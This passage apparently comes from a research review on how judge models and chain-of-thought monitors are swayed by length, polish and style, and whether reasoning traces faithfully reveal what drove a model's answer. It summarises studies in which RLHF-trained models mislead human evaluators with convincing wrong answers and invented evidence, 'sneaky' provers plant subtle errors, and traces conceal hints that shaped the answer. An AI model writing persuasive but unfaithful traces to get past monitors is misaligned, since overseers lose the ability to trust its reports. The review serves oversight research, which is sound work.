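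The effect can be small when the added words add no information. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers without changing their meaning. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the judge, scored these answers 0.04 to 0.32 points higher on a 1-to-10 scale, depending on the benchmark.

Judge models seem to register length more literally than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a response's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. These ratings did not measure quality. Perhaps people call a text verbose when it uses more words than it needs, while judges come closer to counting the words.

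A preference for length can come from human preference data. Developers often train a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. A common version gives each answer a score r and assumes that:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The scores that best fit their choices give the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. People preferred longer answers only mildly and inconsistently, but a model trained on these scores can get the bonus every time it writes more.

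*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model with a reward learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the model produced long responses of lower quality. General-purpose judges may acquire the same preference for long responses, since their developers usually train them on human preferences too. This is an inference, because Singhal and colleagues studied only a reward model and the model trained with it.

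### What happens inside a biased judge

Xu and colleagues also studied how such biases appear in a judge's activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer. They took answers to 4,500 questions and made versions that differed only in a superficial cue. In some versions, they added filler phrases, scholarly wording or citations. In others, they left the answer unchanged and attached a statement, such as a claim about who wrote it or what earlier reviewers thought of it.

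Across seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points, while favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24, even with two kinds of favourable cue that tended to backfire left out. One of these, a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on all nine benchmarks. The only favourable cue that clearly raised that judge's scores was a statement that the answer had been carefully revised, which added about 0.8 points on average. Unlike a pure change of wording, this statement makes a claim about the answer, though it gives no evidence that the answer is right. Scholarly wording raised the same judge's scores by less than 0.2 points.

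To find a bias inside a judge, Xu and colleagues compared its activations for the same answer with and without a cue, using cases in which the cue had clearly changed the score. The differences pointed in similar directions from case to case. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, three to five directions were enough to describe most of each bias. The more informative findings are that the differences were consistent and that several methods of estimating the direction gave related results. Some difference had to exist, because a judge can't give two different scores unless its computations differ.

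The researchers then intervened. They changed the activations at one layer and let the rest of the judge run as usual:

new activation = old activation + α × bias direction

With a positive α, the judge scored a clean answer as if it carried an unfavourable cue. With a negative α, it gave an answer with the cue nearly its original score. Random directions of the same size changed the scores by less than a tenth as much. A direction taken from another kind of bias had an intermediate effect, which suggests that the biases partly overlap inside the judge.

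These experiments show that moving a judge's activations along such a direction is enough to produce or remove the bias. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may not normally work through that direction alone. The interventions covered only three kinds of cue, all of which lower scores, so they do not show how a judge represents the appeal of a polished trace. The experiments also do not link any of the directions to perplexity.

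The directions did help predict errors. Xu and colleagues used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to predict when an unfavourable cue would lower its score, and tested the predictor on three benchmarks they had not used to train it. Given one case where the score fell and one where it did not, the predictor ranked the first as more likely to fall 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text did so about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

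### How rewarding approval can make traces more persuasive

Training can teach a model to exploit its monitor's weaknesses. In a typical setup, the model writes several traces for each problem, and a grader, either a person or a reward model that imitates people's ratings, scores them. Training makes the model more likely to write in the ways that scored well. Because the grader rewards traces that look right, the model can raise its score either by reasoning better or by making its errors harder to notice.

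When a model cannot solve a problem, it can earn reward only by getting the grader to accept a wrong trace. Suppose that a grader accepts 30% of clumsy wrong traces and 60% of convincing wrong ones. A model that learns to write convincingly doubles its reward on these problems without solving any more of them. The grader also makes more mistakes, because training has selected the errors that it tends to miss. This can happen without any intention to deceive on the model's part.

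Wen and colleagues observed this pattern with human evaluators. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. One small model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

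The question-answering model was trained with one of two rewards, based either on general votes for chatbot answers or on people's ratings of arguments for this task. For programs, the reward was based on running a couple of simple tests, as the evaluators tended to do. False acceptance rates cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
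|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more often correct after training, yet people approved more of them. If we treat correctness as unchanged, we can work out where the extra approvals went. Approving one more wrong output raises both approval and the error rate, while approving one more right output raises approval but lowers the error rate. So:

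extra approvals of wrong outputs = (rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2

For programs this gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 percentage points, which is essentially the whole rise in approval. For questions with the general reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise. With the task-specific reward, they contribute 10.8 points, more than the total rise of 6.0, so evaluators must also have rejected more right answers. In all three cases, evaluators became more lenient and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

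The evaluators kept trying. They used the full three minutes on questions before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

Fluency explains only part of why training makes outputs more convincing. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently than the original, which sometimes defended one option and then chose the other. The trained model also invented more convincing evidence, which is a failure of groundedness. The incorrect programs became harder to read and more complicated in structure, so people relied more on their own tests. Training for approval can therefore make an output less fluent if that helps hide its errors.

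Both models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators read arguments and programs, not the long traces of a modern reasoning model. But the mechanism does not depend on the kind of text, so it should apply to traces whenever approval of them counts towards the reward.

### Convincing traces without a reward for convincing anyone

A model may also learn to write persuasive traces when nobody rewards it for doing so. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct to behave in particular ways, such as choosing an immediate reward over a larger delayed one. They then gave each model written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly reinterpreted them in their traces to justify their choices.

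Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours. They distinguish it from unfaithfulness, because a trace may accurately record a biased process.

The researchers then asked an untrained copy of the same small model to check whether answers followed the principles, with and without showing it the trace. In some cases, the copy correctly identified a violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after reading the trace. The number of these cases grew during training for every task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable monitor, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases, and the number did not grow with training.

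The rise in the small monitor's errors is weaker evidence than it looks. Violations became more common during training, so the number of wrongly approved violations could have risen even if each trace was no more persuasive than before. Howe and Carroll also counted only cases where the trace misled the monitor, not those where it helped. They ran each experiment once and reported no error bars. In the main experiments, the prompt asked the model to state what it thought was right before it considered the principles, which may have encouraged it to justify a choice it had already made. When they told the model only to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

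The difference between the two monitors matters because companies often use small, cheap models to monitor larger ones. If a trace convinces the small monitor, that monitor is unlikely to refer the case to a stronger one.

### Rewarding truth before approval

Training against a monitor does not have to make traces misleading. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it to make solutions to school-level mathematics problems easier to check, a quality they call legibility. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, to write solutions that the verifier would accept. Both models came from the GPT-4 family.

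The prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the helpful role, and for incorrect ones that did so when it played the "sneaky" role. In each round, the verifier trained on solutions from earlier provers, so it saw many convincing errors labelled as incorrect. The aim was to train a prover whose correct solutions the verifier accepts (completeness) and a verifier that rejects incorrect solutions, even those written to mislead it (soundness).

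As training progressed, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, which contained subtler errors. The training therefore improved the model's ability both to write clearly and to mislead, and its assigned role determined which ability it used.

The important difference from the experiments by Wen and colleagues is that the helpful prover's reward puts correctness before approval. Any correct solution earns more than any incorrect one, however convincing, and approval matters only among correct solutions. The invented figures below compare this with two simpler rewards. In the last column, a wrong solution earns nothing and a correct one earns 1 plus its chance of approval, which is one rule that fits this description.

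| Solution | Reward for approval | Reward for correctness | Correctness first, then approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and clumsy | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong but convincing | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Right but hard to follow | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right and clear | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

Rewarding a model only for approval favours convincing wrong solutions over correct ones that are hard to follow. Rewarding only correctness avoids this but doesn't encourage clear writing, and Kirchner and colleagues found that it made solutions harder for people to evaluate. Their own method kept solutions legible but gave up some accuracy, a loss they call a legibility tax.

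Wen and colleagues also tried a reward based only on correctness, and their results support the same distinction. The models became more accurate, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than under the approval-based rewards. People often found the models' arguments for their answers unconvincing, since training had not improved them. When evaluators judged programs, they became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

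Both experiments relied on problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues could reward correct answers because a program compared each final answer with an answer key. Developers have no such key for many of the judgements they most want monitors to make, such as whether a model acted honestly during a long task. If they use a monitor's verdict as the reward instead, they are again training the model to win approval.

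An answer key also checks only the answer, so a solution with two slips that cancel out, like trace B, would count as correct. So would trace D, with its valid arithmetic and copied answer, and a verifier would have good reason to find it convincing. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets a reader confirm that the answer is right, whether or not the model reached it that way.

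## Can faithfulness be read from the text of a trace at all?

A monitor with no fluency bias could still misjudge a trace, because the text may not contain the information the monitor needs. Trace D reads just like an honest calculation, even though its answer was copied from a note.

Researchers study how common such traces are with tests like these, which cover what the model does as well as what it writes.

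| Test | What the researchers do | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Add a hint to the question | If the answer changes, does the trace admit the hint? |
| Truncation or corruption | Cut the trace short or plant a mistake in it | Does the answer change? |
| Deletion | Remove one step | Does the model write a later step differently? |
| Resampling | Let the model continue many times from before and after a step | Does the step make the answer more likely? |

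### Planting a hint

The hint in the hint test works like the note in trace D. The model answers a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researchers take the hint to be the cause and check whether the trace acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

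Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their main result, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), was that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint cited a Stanford professor who believed the wrong answer, and another told the model it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Others placed the answer in the question's metadata, in a description of the grading system or in an answer key that someone had obtained without permission. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%.

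By this measure, a monitor looking for hints could catch about 70% of the cases by reading the trace. In the other 30%, the text might contain nothing for the monitor to detect, in which case removing all fluency bias would not help.

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge may have accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A faithfulness rate is therefore specific to the hints and judge used, as well as to the model.

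The test also covers only hints that lead to wrong answers. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The note in trace D was helpful, so the usual test would exclude it.

*Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. Each sentence might then be one the model could have written without the hint, so a reader would have no particular sentence to object to.

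*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace that omits a hint may just be incomplete. Its experiments measured how often at least one of many traces sampled for a question acknowledged the hint. When the hint cited a professor, the small model gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 90% with 16 samples, while two other models stayed below 50%. For two other types of hint, extra samples made little difference.

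Some increase is inevitable, though. If each trace has a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 0.89

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful traces may help explain the model's behaviour, but it is little help to a monitor, which usually has only one trace to read.

Which text the monitor reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to search for hints in both the trace and the final response. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the hint appeared in the trace but not in the response. It appeared only in the response in just 0.5%. Even an imperfect trace can therefore contain much that the final response leaves out.

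### Damaging the trace

If an answer depends on the trace, damaging the trace should affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose work Young summarises, cut Claude models' traces short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. The effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a faithfulness score of this kind ranges from under 10% to over 60%.

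If a model gives the same answer after we damage its trace, the result is hard to interpret. Suppose we delete the multiplication from trace D. The model that copied the note will still answer £8, but so will a model that ignored the note and can do the multiplication without writing it down. The test shows that neither model needed the deleted text, but not which of them described its reasoning accurately.

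This problem can make the test misleading. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared traces from problems that a model had solved unaided with traces in which a hint had changed the answer. At telling the two groups apart, a standard measure based on deletions scored 0.39 for a Llama model and 0.25 for a Qwen model. Both scores are below the 0.5 expected from guessing because the measure tended to rate the hint-led traces as more faithful. This is probably because the models could already solve the problems in the first group, so deleting parts of those traces rarely changed the answer.

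Models also keep writing after they have settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine models to estimate when each had committed to its answer, and compared this with when the trace reached that answer. The two often differed, most commonly because the reasoning in the trace continued after the model had committed. The later steps may be valid and well written, but they do not record how the model formed its answer.

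In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) added text to traces instead of removing it. The insertions reliably changed the answers of three reasoning models, so the models were using what their traces contained. But when the researchers asked the models to explain their new answers, the models failed to mention the inserted reasoning in more than 90% of cases with extreme hints. A monitor that relied on these explanations would usually have missed the inserted text, even though it was visible in the trace.

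### Are longer traces more faithful?

Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to be more confident in an answer when its explanation is longer. But according to Young, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so a trace's length may not justify that extra confidence.

Young found no consistent relationship when comparing models. The table shows the three models with the longest typical traces and the three with the shortest.

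| Model | Median trace length (tokens) | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 39.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 73.1% |

The average faithfulness rate is 69% for the first three models and 66% for the last three. This is consistent with the earlier result, because each model's unfaithful traces could be longer than its faithful ones even if models that write more are no less faithful overall. A monitor judging one trace from a known model needs the comparison within that model, which Young did not report.

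*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead measured whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first one's behaviour. The more reasoning the first model had written beforehand, the less its explanation helped, though the correlation was weak. This may be because difficult questions lead to longer reasoning and make behaviour harder to predict. Setting the models to reason more made Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations slightly more helpful but had no effect on GPT-5.2's.

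Difficulty might also explain why Chen, Benton and colleagues found that unfaithful traces were longer, if models write more on hard questions and are less open about hints there. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found no simple link between a trace's length and whether the confidence it expressed matched other estimates of the model's confidence.

None of these results justifies either trusting a trace because it is long or forcing traces to be short. The survey on trustworthiness mentions earlier work suggesting that length penalties may make responses less faithful. A sentence acknowledging a hint does not improve the answer, so a length penalty could lead the model to drop it.

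### Can readers tell which step mattered?

A trace might contain the right information in a form that readers misunderstand. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could identify which earlier sentence in a trace had influenced a later one.

The researchers used traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B for 15 school-level mathematics problems. To find which sentences in a trace caused a later one, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept everything else the same and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a later sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which was a cause. As a clue, it also showed how the later sentence would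 have begun without that cause.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48% right. Those with a background in science or experience of AI did no better, and neither did those who took longer. At least half the participants agreed on an answer to 25 of the questions, but that answer was right for only 40% of them.

The main objection is that deleting a sentence can reveal a trivial dependence on wording. In one of the paper's examples, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A sensible reader might choose the earlier sentence that gives this length. But deleting that sentence makes no difference, because the question also states the length. Under the deletion test, the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without this filler, the model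 begins its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

Getting this question wrong does not mean a reader has misunderstood how the model solved the problem. The method may also exaggerate small effects, because the model always chose its most probable next word. If two openings were almost equally likely, a slight change could produce a completely different sentence.

Not every question has this flaw. In another example, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" depends on an earlier proposal to calculate 25% of 16, and participants chose that proposal most often. They answered 37.8% of questions correctly on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. A score below chance suggests that people were following some consistent rule that the test marked as wrong, such as looking for the source of the information. Levy and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people cannot predict how removing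 a sentence would change what the model writes next, but weaker evidence that people misread how a model reaches its answers.

### Finding the turning points

Resampling can measure a step's effect on the answer itself. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a step as its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

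Here s is the question and the trace so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model reaches its original answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same chance after the model adds step a. The researchers estimated both by running 50 continuations from each point and counting how many reached that answer.

In one geometry problem, the model checked itself twice in similar words. The first time, it wondered whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and the chance of reaching its final answer did not change. Later, it wondered whether the error lay in the coordinates of point A. This led it to a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%:

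A(s, a) = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

With 50 continuations from each point, the standard error of this difference is about 0.08, so the increase is far too large to be chance. Du and colleagues write that the two checks look equally important from their text alone. This is slightly exaggerated because the second check identifies a specific point, although checking a specific suspicion can also turn up nothing.

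The researchers then tested whether models could identify consequential steps by reading the trace. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the main tests, about 2% of steps met this standard. To allow for noise in the labels, the researchers estimated the achievable score by measuring how well half of the continuations could predict labels derived from the other half. The best of four untrained judge models reached only a ninth of that score on one set of mathematics problems and a sixth on another.

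Training helped, but mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. The trained models, called critics, ranked steps by importance, and the table shows how many of the steps in their top 0.5% were consequential.

| Trace ended in | Critics, familiar problem sets | Achievable | Critics, new problem set | Achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 55–60% | about 61% | 55–72% | about 62% |
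| A right answer | 8–16% | 72% | 18–29% | 56% |

In traces with wrong answers, the critics' top choices were about as accurate as the noise allowed, although their accuracy fell as they selected more steps. In traces with right answers, they found few of the consequential steps. This may be partly because the consequential step in a trace with a wrong answer is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. Mistakes may also be easier to recognise than good ideas.

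Most of these results come from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters and its thinking mode turned off. The critics might improve with more training, so their failure does not prove that the information is missing from the text. Advantage is also a narrow measure of importance. A capable model will almost always work out Mara's change correctly, so the multiplication in its trace has an advantage of about zero even if the model relies on it. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating a logical expression. A trace can therefore be faithful even if no reader can identify its turning points.

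Advantage may be more useful for detecting cases like trace D. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 accounts of personal disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, 15% did, and agreement with that verdict rose from 37% to 95%. The suggestion had apparently settled most answers before the reasoning began. This sign of influence can appear even if the trace never mentions the cue, but detecting it requires running the model many times.

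### Faults that are visible in the text

Judge models detect unfaithful traces better when the fault is visible in the text. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful, then compared 11 automatic methods for finding the unfaithful ones. Judge models usually agreed with the experts most, and did better than methods that altered the trace and checked whether the answer changed.

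One simple method used perplexity to measure fluency. Its average F1 score was 37 out of 100, compared with 40 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of unfaithful traces that a method flags with the share of flagged traces that are actually unfaithful. Fluency therefore did not help predict the experts' verdicts.

The experts could not see inside the models either. They relied on visible signs, of which skipped steps were the most common, so the benchmark measures how well judges agree with expert readers. The judges and the experts would probably both pass trace D.

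Judges found it harder to spot unfaithful traces from more capable models. On questions about common misconceptions, the best judge's F1 score was 76 for traces by Qwen2.5-7B and 51 for traces by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more plausible unfaithful traces. F1 scores also tend to fall when unfaithful traces are rarer, but that is unlikely to explain this gap, because random guessing scored 35 on both models' traces. It may explain some of the other gaps in the study.

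Mittal and Arike (2026) planted the faults in *C2-Faith* themselves, so they did not need expert opinion to identify the bad steps. They started with 450 mathematics solutions in which human reviewers had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step in each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the step before. Three judges read the earlier steps and decided whether the next one followed. The last two columns give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published rates.

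| Judge | Planted bad steps caught | Sound steps flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 2.15 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 2.15 | 0.54 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 | 0.07 |

DeepSeek caught more bad steps than GPT-4.1 only because it was stricter. The two were equally good at telling bad steps from sound ones, and o4-mini was better than either.

All three did worse when they had to find the bad step in a complete solution, which is closer to a monitor's normal task. They flagged 88% to 94% of the solutions with a planted fault, but also 40% to 55% of the sound ones. They identified the exact step in only 56% to 68% of cases. Sensitivity for o4-mini fell from 2.66 to about 1.8.

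In the single-step test, o4-mini was more likely to miss faults in steps that contained more prose and fewer mathematical symbols. When it wrongly accepted a step, it tended to describe the step as a natural continuation without checking it against the earlier ones. One would expect this from a judge that relied on plausibility, although steps in prose may also be harder to check.

Judges were much worse at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike removed between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4.

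| Middle steps removed | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

A typical solution has 13 steps, and removing 70% of the middle ones leaves seven. The judges still rated such solutions about 3 out of 4. Park and colleagues showed that people also find missing steps harder to notice than contradictions or invented details.

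It is uncertain how far the judges overrated these solutions, because GPT-4.1, one of the three judges, also set the reference scores. It had access to the original solution and the deleted steps, but no human checked its scores. There is no sign that setting the references gave GPT-4.1 an advantage as a judge, since o4-mini's average was closer to the reference at every level. The amount of overrating is also uncertain because a competent reader may have been able to fill in some of the deleted steps.

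Mittal and Arike test two qualities that they call forms of faithfulness. In this report's terms, the qualities are step validity and completeness. A judge with a perfect score on both would still approve trace D.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Even when a trace mentions a hint, readers can disagree about whether it is faithful. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 hint-led traces. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful. A second method used the same search but sent any trace without a match to a panel of three judge models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the model had relied on the hint, rated 69.7% faithful.

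The difference between the last two methods depended heavily on the type of hint.

| Hint | Keywords, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For the professor hint, the panel method rated 883 traces faithful that Sonnet rated unfaithful, and the reverse happened only twice. In a typical example from Young, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the problem and writes that it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement. Sonnet treats the mention as incidental, because the trace presents B as the result of the model's own analysis.

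Young considers both readings defensible, but the design of the experiment favours Sonnet's verdict. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. In a trace like this, the model mentions what drove its answer but denies that it had any influence. Such a trace may be especially persuasive because the reader sees an expert's opinion supported by an apparently independent analysis.

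The looser standard is still useful because a monitor that detects any mention of the professor can have the question rerun without the hint, whether or not the trace admits relying on it. The stricter standard is better for estimating how faithful a model is because it is closer to the definition of faithfulness, although Sonnet had no more access to the models' inner workings than the keyword search did.

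The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet's verdicts, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young recommends applying at least two classifiers to the same traces and reporting the range of results. By that standard, we cannot conclude that DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful from the gap between the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues found and Young's 74.8%.

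## Does paraphrasing a trace or hiding its style help the monitor?

Style blinding removes or equalises a trace's style before the monitor sees it. It can't help with trace D, whose text contains no sign that the model copied its answer. But some faulty traces contain a sign of the fault, such as a passing mention of a hint or a step that doesn't follow, and a monitor may be more likely to notice that sign when the trace's polish is hidden. Rewriting the trace could also remove the sign.

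Many monitors outside the AI companies already read a rewritten trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of tools for governing AI models in use, OpenAI shows API users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the raw traces, and one of Anthropic's display modes shows a summary written by a model. These summaries may have other purposes, but they change a trace's style and can lose evidence, just as deliberately hiding the style from a monitor can.

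### Ways to hide style

| Procedure | Style it removes | Evidence it may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase every trace with one model | Word choice, rhythm, clumsy grammar | Hesitation, false starts, errors and gaps that the paraphraser repairs |
| Rewrite to a fixed template | Order, layout and most wording | Backtracking, and anything else the template has no field for |
| Reduce to claims and dependencies | Almost everything except content | Remarks that no later step needs, such as a mention of a hint |
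| Equalise length | Apparent effort | Whatever the cut or summary leaves out |
| Strip formatting | Headings, bold type, bullet points | Layout that carries meaning, as in tables and code |
| Strip expressions of confidence | "Definitely", "perhaps" | The model's own doubts about a step |

Paraphrasing is the simplest of these methods to set up. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) reports that paraphrasing changes style much more than content, and that text paraphrased by a language model becomes more like the model's own writing. So if one model paraphrases every trace, the traces should end up sounding alike.

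The main risk is that the paraphraser repairs the trace, for example by correcting the £14 in trace B or quietly filling in a step that the original skipped. Withholding the question gives the paraphraser less information for making repairs, though it can still notice that four times £3 is not £14. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) withheld the question when they had a model rewrite students' mathematics in textbook style, and they told the model to keep every error, omission and unfinished step. But in the same prompt they asked it to replace vague expressions with precise language, which could turn a muddled step into a clear one.

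Adding more rules may not solve this. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B often followed only some of its 19 rewriting instructions when it received them all at once. Splitting the work into two passes gave more consistent results.

A template replaces free wording with fixed fields, such as the answer, the facts used and the steps. Zhou and colleagues used a strict version when they rewrote pairs of answers in the judge's usual style. The two texts had to be identical except for their essential content. They used a checklist to check whether the texts met this requirement and whether the rewriter had made up any phrasing. This suits multiple-choice answers, where the essential content is a few words. In a long trace, the essential content may be most of the text, and whoever designs the template has to decide in advance what is essential.

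Reducing the trace to a list of claims and their dependencies goes further. Trace B would become "four pens at £3 come to £14", which depends on the question, and "£20 minus £14 is £8", which depends on the question and the first claim. Both errors remain and are probably easier to see. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in traces, uses GPT-5 to build such a structure by naming the earlier steps that each checkable step relies on.

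The rules for building these lists can remove evidence about faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) tells its extracting model not to invent steps or facts, and to list only as many earlier steps as the conclusion logically needs. Suppose trace D began with "The note says £8, but I'll work it out." The arithmetic leads to £8 without this remark, so a minimal list would omit it, even though it is the only sign of what drove the answer. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracts claims from traces and discards any that are ill-formed or that the nearby text does not support. This makes the map of the reasoning cleaner, but it may also remove garbled claims that a monitor should see.

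A paraphraser can also hide a gap in a trace's reasoning by blending the missing premise into the text. When a step relies on an unstated premise, such as "a father is a parent", *VeriCoT* (2025) has a model propose it as a separate item, so a monitor can see what the model added.

Final responses suggest how much information a tidied-up trace can lose. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a monitor that read only the response would have missed more than 90% of the hints that two of the models acknowledged in their traces, though cut-off outputs explain a little of this for one model. The paper recommends treating any mismatch between trace and response as a warning sign, which requires the monitor to see both.

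Stripping formatting probably loses the least information, and a simple program can do it, so no model can repair the reasoning along the way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five judge models strongly preferred formatted text to plain text with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Formatting rarely misled the judges that Yin and colleagues tested, but in their pairs one answer was right and the other wrong. When the content is identical, a judge has little besides formatting to choose by, so its preference may matter less when the content differs.

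Length is harder to equalise. Cutting every trace to the same number of words may remove the faulty step, padding adds text that a judge may react to, and summarising lets a model choose what to omit. Comparing only traces of similar length avoids all three problems but limits which traces a monitor can compare.

Removing expressions of confidence would counter the effect that Park and colleagues found for assertive wording, but it would also hide any uncertainty the model expressed. A template could record that uncertainty in a separate field.

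### How blinding can help or hurt

Suppose that a judge scores each trace by adding up the evidence that it is faithful, its polish and some random noise:

score = evidence + 1.5 × polish + noise

The noise is independent for each score and has a standard deviation of 1. A rough but faithful trace (evidence 1, polish 0) competes with a polished but unfaithful one (evidence 0, polish 1). The judge ranks them correctly if the faithful trace gets the higher score. The noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, so:

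P(correct) = Φ[(evidence gap + 1.5 × polish gap) / √2]

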